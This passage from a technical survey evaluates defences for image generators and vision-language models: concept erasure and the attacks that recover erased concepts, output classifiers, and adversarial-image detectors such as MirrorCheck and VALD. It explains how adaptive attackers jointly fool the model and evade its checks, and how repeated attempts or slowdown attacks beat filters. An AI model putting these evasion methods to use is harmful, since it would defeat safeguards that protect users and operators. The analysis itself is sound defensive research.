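The noisy original $z_t$ is $\alpha_t$ times the original plus $\sigma_t$ times the noise. Suppose one value is 4 in the original and 1 in the clothed copy, with α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and noise of 0.5. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.5. The correct noise prediction would be 0.5, but the model learns to predict (3.5 − 0.8 × 1)/0.6 = 4.5, so subtracting the predicted noise, scaled by σ, and dividing by α gives the clothed value of 1. The model learns this both with the prompt and with an empty one, and a retention term keeps its predictions for the clothed pictures unchanged.

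The defense depends mainly on the empty prompt. TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases when the team erased it using only the prompted half, compared with 2% when they used only the unprompted half. Their results for nudity are below, with CLIP scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | FID | CLIP score | TINA+ | CCE | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.0 | 26.6 | 42.4% | 3.5% | 39.8% |
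| AdvUnlearn | 15.4 | 24.1 | 44.9% | 49.3% | 0.7% |
| STEREO | 15.7 | 25.3 | 47.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| VisualErase | 15.5 | 26.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO did no better against TINA+ than the model that had never unlearned anything, which is good evidence that they hide a concept instead of removing it. The practical importance of this is less clear, because inversion attacks generally start from an existing picture and work back to the noise that would produce it, and someone who already has the picture doesn't need the model to generate it. The hidden concept matters more if further training can bring it back.

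VisualErase's three zeros also call for some caution. VisualErase trains with an empty prompt, which is the condition TINA+ exploits, and nobody has yet built an attack for this defence. Its main quality tests are FID and CLIP score on everyday captions, which don't show how neighbouring concepts were affected. The CCE results are also odd, because the attack succeeded on 3.5% of attempts against the original model and 49.3% against AdvUnlearn. It should be easier to find a word for nudity in a model that still responds to the real one. *BARRIER* reports a rate of 94.7% for the original model.

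Results for the same method vary widely between papers. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against STEREO in 0% of cases in this test, 4.2% in *BARRIER* and 14.1% in *AEGIS*. P4D's success rate ranged from 0% to 45.8%. The papers count nudity differently, and Xiang and colleagues use a stricter judge, but these differences can't fully explain the variation. A developer choosing an eraser would have to rerun the attacks.

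Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Newer generators such as FLUX use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of movement instead of noise. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) states that ESD doesn't work on such models and that adversarial methods aren't directly supported on them. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), published a month later, lists ESD among its baselines for FLUX.1 Schnell, so at least the basic method can be adapted. Wang and colleagues found that erasing a concept damages neighbouring concepts on FLUX too.

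Besides retraining the model, developers can edit its weights with a formula, which takes seconds, or steer it away from a concept each time it runs. According to *TEA* (2026), both methods remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and steering adds computation to every request.

### Checking the finished picture

A classifier that checks the finished picture doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can recognise nudity even when an invented word has got past the eraser. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter classifier from Google, built on the Gemma 3 VLM, that checks for sexually explicit, violent and dangerous content. The team generated difficult training pictures to cover borderline cases.

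Like a guard model for text, such a filter protects only a service that runs it, as Srivatsan and colleagues point out. The main advantage of erasure is that it changes the model's weights, so it stays in place wherever the model is run.

Attackers also get many tries at a picture generator, because each run starts from different noise. If a filter misses 5% of harmful pictures and the misses are independent, an attacker who generates 20 harmful pictures has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A service should therefore count each user's blocked attempts as well as block pictures.

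Filters also flag harmless pictures. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet, a nudity detector common in this research, often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, so they replaced it with a VLM-based judge. In their test on erasing Taylor Swift, a celebrity detector counted eight pictures as successful attacks, but the team inspected them and found that none looked like her. Such errors would block harmless pictures in a live service, and in research they make erasure methods look less effective than they are.

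A fidelity check instead tests whether a picture matches the prompt. Software splits the prompt into questions, and a VLM answers them from the picture. For "a brown horse to the left of a red barn", the questions would be whether there is a horse, whether it is brown, whether there is a barn, whether the barn is red, and whether the horse is on the left. If only the last answer is no, the picture scores four out of five. (MirrorCheck does the reverse, generating a picture to check a text.) A CLIP score would take less compute, but it barely reflects which object is on which side.

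The questions cover only what the user asked for, so an unwanted nude figure behind the barn would not lower the score. The VLM can also answer incorrectly. If it associates baseball players with caps, it might confirm a cap that is missing from the image. Most importantly, a fidelity check measures only how closely the image matches the request, so an image that exactly matches a harmful request gets a full score. The service therefore also needs a content classifier.

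### When the request is the problem

In January 2026, Reuters reported that users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied, and some of the pictures showed children. Later that month, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The failure was mainly one of policy. The users asked in plain words, so a more robust eraser would have made little difference. Erasing nudity would not have stopped the bikini pictures, and a classifier for explicit content could reasonably have passed many of them. The pictures were abusive because the real people in them had not agreed to them, which no classifier can detect from the pixels. A rule against undressing people in uploaded photographs would have stopped most of the requests before Grok generated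 anything. The pictures of children are harder to explain as a policy failure, because an output check should have caught at least some of them, though outsiders can't tell which checks xAI was running.

The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026 under an amending law that entered into force on 27 July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

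## Do the checks hold against an attacker who knows them, and what do they cost?

Most published detection rates for checks on false answers come from attackers who ignored the check. They altered a picture of horses until the VLM described a giraffe, and the check then looked for side effects. An attacker who knows about the check has two goals: the VLM must write the false sentence, and the check must let it through. If $C(x)$ is the check's suspicion score for picture $x$, the attacker can search within the usual budget for the change that minimises

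$$L(x+\delta, q, \hat{y}) + \lambda\, C(x+\delta)$$

where λ sets how much weight evasion gets. A fair adaptive test counts a success only when both goals are met, since a picture that passes the check but leaves the caption true harms nobody.

Research on image classifiers suggests that checks may fail against an attacker who knows them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed that attackers could evade ten published detectors by taking them into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that many defences had seemed strong only because they gave the attacker misleading gradients. Attackers who worked around the gradients broke most of these defences.

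### What a robust detector would imply

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved a result that helps to judge such claims. A classifier $F$ with a detector attached returns either a label or a flag. $F$ is robust at distance ε on picture $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and gives every picture within ε of $x$ either the correct label or a flag.

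From $F$, one can build a classifier $G$ that never flags anything. Given a picture $z$, $G$ searches all pictures within ε/2 of $z$ for one that $F$ doesn't flag, and returns $F$'s label for it. Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ to $z$, a distance of at most ε/2:

1. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself lies within ε/2 of $z$ and $F$ doesn't flag it.
2. Whatever picture the search finds is within ε/2 of $z$, and therefore within ε of $x$.
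3. $F$ gives every such picture the correct label or a flag. This one has no flag, so its label is correct.

$G$ is therefore robust at ε/2, but it is useless in practice. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 338,688 values in a LLaVA-sized picture has up to nine possible settings, and $G$ might have to try every combination.

The result helps us judge whether a reported detection rate is plausible. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's response-profile detector, which compares a picture with a fixed set of general prompts, caught 92.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with a budget of about 10/255, while flagging 5% of clean ones. If those rates held against every possible attack, $G$ would be wrong at 5/255 on at most 12.1% of pictures, plus those that CLIP mislabels anyway. That would be extraordinary for a CLIP encoder not trained on attacked pictures, so the detection rate probably wouldn't hold against a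 determined attacker.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to free text. It needs a definite line between right and wrong answers, and a caption that calls a white frisbee a white plate falls near that line. If a judge could sort every caption into acceptable and unacceptable, the three steps would still work, but most checks on captions are claimed to catch only large errors. The proof is also harder to apply when a check picks its models at random, because a search through so many pictures will find one that passes by luck. There is no settled record of how robust the best captioning models are, either, so it's harder to tell when a claim is too good to be true.

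### MirrorCheck against an attacker who knows its encoders

MirrorCheck generates an image from the model's caption and compares it with the input image. Fares and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker has conflicting goals, because the caption must be far from the truth to make the attack worthwhile, yet the image generated from it must resemble the input to pass the check.

A person would notice the mismatch, but an image encoder fooled by the attack may not detect it. Against that encoder, progress toward one of the attacker's two goals also helps with the other.

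To counter this, a stochastic version of MirrorCheck picks its encoders and image generator at random, and adds fresh noise to the encoders' weights before each use. Fares and colleagues ran two adaptive tests. The table shows detection accuracy in one of them, where guessing would score 50%.

| Encoders in the check | Attacker knows all | Attacker knows all, weights noisy | Attacker knows all but one | Attacker knows all but one, weights noisy |
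|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% | 75% | 90% |

A check with one known encoder was no better than chance. With five known encoders and no noise, accuracy was 75%, compared with 87% against an ordinary attack on the same captioning model. The team writes that accuracy "remains high" when the attacker knows every encoder, but that overstates most of the results in the second column. All the figures are multiples of five points, which suggests about 20 pictures per test, so a gap of five or ten points may be a difference of one or two pictures.

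The other test looks much better for the defence. The attacker had to prepare for a pool of ten encoders, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. At the highest noise level, accuracy was 71% when the check used one encoder and 99% when it used all ten.

There are good reasons to doubt the 99%. With the same settings, the check was only 92% accurate against an ordinary attack transferred from another model. An attacker who knows the check can always fall back on that ordinary attack, so a well-run adaptive attack shouldn't be easier to catch. The team optimised each picture for only 100 steps, and had to approximate the gradient because the VLM's output reaches the image generator as text, which gradients can't pass through. They also attacked only ten image–target pairs, and even if none had evaded the check, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 26%.

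Evading the check left the attacker with less control over the caption. The average similarity between the caption the attacker wanted and the caption the model wrote fell from 0.73 under the ordinary attack to between 0.60 and 0.67 under the adaptive ones. This somewhat supports the idea that evading the check conflicts with producing the wanted caption. A longer attack might achieve both, though, since extra iterations made Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attacks far more successful.

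### Response profiles and added noise

When Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector against attacks designed with it in mind, it performed much worse than in their ordinary tests. The figures below are AUC, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Pictures and attack | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 99.6% | 78.6% |
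| CIFAR-10, spatial distortion | 99.9% | 76.9% |
| STL-10, PGD | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| STL-10, Carlini–Wagner | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| STL-10, spatial distortion | 99.5% | 84.1% |

The two columns come from different experiments, so they aren't strictly comparable, but differences in setup are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

Under adaptive attack, the detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 averages 79.3%. If the scores of clean and attacked pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC catches only about 31% of attacks when its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean pictures. Under the same assumption, the detector should catch 93% of attacks in the ordinary PGD test, which is almost exactly what the team measured, so the assumption seems reasonable here.

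Four older detectors, which measure distances and densities among CLIP's vectors, did worse. They averaged between 65.6% and 69.3% on CIFAR-10, each against an attack designed for it. So response profiles seem to be an improvement, but not one that would stop an attacker who has studied them.

The random noise that Malik and colleagues added to pictures still helped against an attacker who expected it, but not against a fully white-box adaptive attacker, so they recommend it only as a defence against black-box attacks.

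The distinction probably depends on what stays secret. An attacker who expects noise has to find a change that works across many noisy copies, whereas one who could predict the exact noise would need a change that works on only one. A service that relies on noise should therefore draw new noise for every request. However, this gives an attacker who can resubmit the same picture a new draw each time. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of being stopped, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

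### VALD and the cropping attack

VALD withstood M-Attack, the closest thing to an adaptive test it has faced. M-Attack prepares its images to survive cropping, but not blur or JPEG compression, and it wasn't designed to beat VALD.

VALD's structure may also help an attacker who prepares for it. VALD tests the encoder's vectors first and then the descriptions, and it repairs an answer only if both tests detect an attack, so the attacker needs to evade only one. Even if the repair ran, it would probably keep a giraffe that most of the descriptions mentioned.

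Kadvil and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the detector is more likely to miss an attacked picture if it clears more pictures early. They also claim that VALD can handle attacks optimised for the target model, but their results support this only for attacks on the VLM alone, not on the VLM and VALD together.

By contrast, the main tests of hardened models use adaptive attacks. Malik and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained LLaVA using its own weights and gradients. Comparing a check's 99% detection rate with a hardened model's halved caption score can therefore make the check look clearly better, even though the two defences faced very different attacks.

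### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose a service receives one million pictures, of which 100 are attacked. Its check catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean pictures:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Clean (999,900) | 49,995 | 949,905 |

About one alarm in 556 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 clean pictures. Published tests with a few thousand pictures are too small to measure a rate that low with any precision.

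A second check would solve much of the problem if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. At the same rates, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 2,500 false ones. VALD's results suggest that assuming independence is too optimistic. Its first test flags 5% of clean pictures, and its second clears only about a fifth of those. Pictures that score as unusual on one test tend to score as unusual on the other.

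Fares and colleagues tested this by raising the share of clean pictures in their test set from 50% to 99.9%. MirrorCheck performed at or near its best at the highest share, and they conclude that it stays reliable when attacks are rare. Accuracy can't support that conclusion, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on such a set. AUC can't either, because it doesn't depend on the mix of clean and attacked pictures. In one of the team's tests, the five-encoder version caught 87% of attacks and flagged 13% of clean pictures. On the million pictures above, it would raise 87 real alarms and about 130,000 false ones.

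### What the checks cost to run

False alarms do much less harm when a flag only triggers further work. VALD has the VLM generate ten extra descriptions of a picture only if the picture fails a first test, which roughly 5% of clean pictures do. This averages half an extra description per clean picture instead of ten.

The timings that Kadvil and colleagues report give a rough estimate of the average time per picture when almost all traffic is clean. About 95% of pictures take 1.9 seconds, 1% take 20.1 seconds because the second test clears them, and 4% take the full 22.9 seconds. The average is 2.9 seconds, versus 1.8 without a defence. The next table extends the published timings to a million pictures on one GPU. The teams used different GPUs, so only large differences are meaningful.

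| Method | Time per picture | One million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA without a check | 1.8 s | 21 days |
| LLaVA with VALD, nearly all pictures clean | 2.9 s | 34 days |
| LLaVA with every stage of VALD on every picture | 22.9 s | 265 days |
| LLaVA with SmoothVLM | 52.7 s | 610 days |
| MirrorCheck | 15 s | 174 days |
| Response profiles, without writing an answer | 0.03 s | 8 hours |

MirrorCheck reports that drawing with fewer steps cuts the check's time to 1.2 seconds, but that figure seems to include only the caption and the drawing. The paper lists the similarity calculation at about 10 seconds, which fewer drawing steps wouldn't shorten, so the full check may take closer to 11 seconds.

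VALD's low overhead also depends on attacks being rare. If 10% of the pictures were attacked, the average time per picture would be about 4.9 seconds, or 2.7 times as long as without a defence, although Kadvil and colleagues write that the overhead stays minimal even with many attacked pictures. An attacker could slow the service for everybody without fooling the model, by sending many pictures that set off both tests, because each takes about 12 times as long as an ordinary one.

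### What should happen after a flag?

Refusing to answer is the simplest response, but in the example it would deny an answer to about 555 people for every attack it stopped. That may be acceptable if the check looks for jailbreaks and a single harmful answer could have serious consequences. Refusing makes little sense for captions, where the user has usually done nothing wrong. A visible refusal also tells attackers that the check flagged their picture, so they can adjust it and try again.

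Asking the model again helps only if the picture changes, because the same picture tends to produce the same false answer. The service would need to alter the picture or ask the user for a new one, which is easy for someone identifying a mushroom in the woods to take but impossible for someone who found the picture on a website.

Repair suits descriptions best. With VALD, a false alarm delays the answer by about 21 seconds and, on average, doesn't measurably reduce caption quality. But a repaired answer sounds as confident as any other, even when the copies shared the error the attacker introduced or the repair dropped a true detail. For jailbreaks, there is often no correct answer to recover, and a repair that keeps what most answers have in common could keep the harmful part.

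People are hard to fool with changes too small to see, and they can easily tell horses from a giraffe. But reviewing all 50,085 flagged pictures at 30 seconds each would take about 417 hours. A moderation service could reduce this work by repairing every flagged answer and sending a reviewer only the cases where the repair changed the verdict. This would also hide from the attacker which pictures had been flagged, at least until the reviewer overruled the model.

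### Do training and checks add up?

There is some evidence that hardening a model and checking its answers can reinforce each other. Malik and colleagues found that the prompt changes that had barely helped ordinary LLaVA gave further gains on their hardened models. Adding noise to the picture also helped the hardened models somewhat, though much less than it helped ordinary LLaVA.

Neither of these is a detector, and detectors that look for instability may work poorly on adversarially trained models. In Malik and colleagues' adversarially trained model, noise moved the vectors of attacked and clean pictures by similar amounts. VALD's first test sets its threshold so that 95% of clean pictures pass. If attacked pictures are about as stable as clean ones, nearly 95% of them would pass too. This is an inference from the measurements, which neither team tested. Kadvil and colleagues compared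 VALD with FARE as a rival and did not report running VALD on a hardened encoder.

The missed attacks could still harm the captions. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, the hardened model's average caption score was 43.5, less than half its clean score. So a model can have fairly stable vectors and still write poor captions, although the stability measurements may have used a weaker attack.

Some invented numbers show how this could affect the choice of defence. Suppose attacks spoil every answer from an ordinary model and a check repairs 99% of them, so 1% of attacks succeed. Suppose attacks spoil only half the answers from a hardened model, but the check catches just 30% of those, so 35% of attacks succeed. Adding hardening to the check has then made the defence worse. But if the attacker learns to get past the check, every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, compared with half of those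 on the hardened model. On these numbers, hardening helps only when the check fails, so it is worth having only if attackers are likely to study the defence.

Running VALD on LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L under the ensemble attack would show how large this effect is. The results should include how many attacked pictures VALD flags and how wrong the answers are for the ones it misses.

Checks that compare content may combine better with adversarial training than checks that measure stability. An attacker can fool the encoders that MirrorCheck uses to compare the picture with the drawing. Adversarially training those encoders would make it much harder to match a picture of horses to a drawing of a giraffe, and the attacker might then actually face the contradiction that Fares and colleagues describe.
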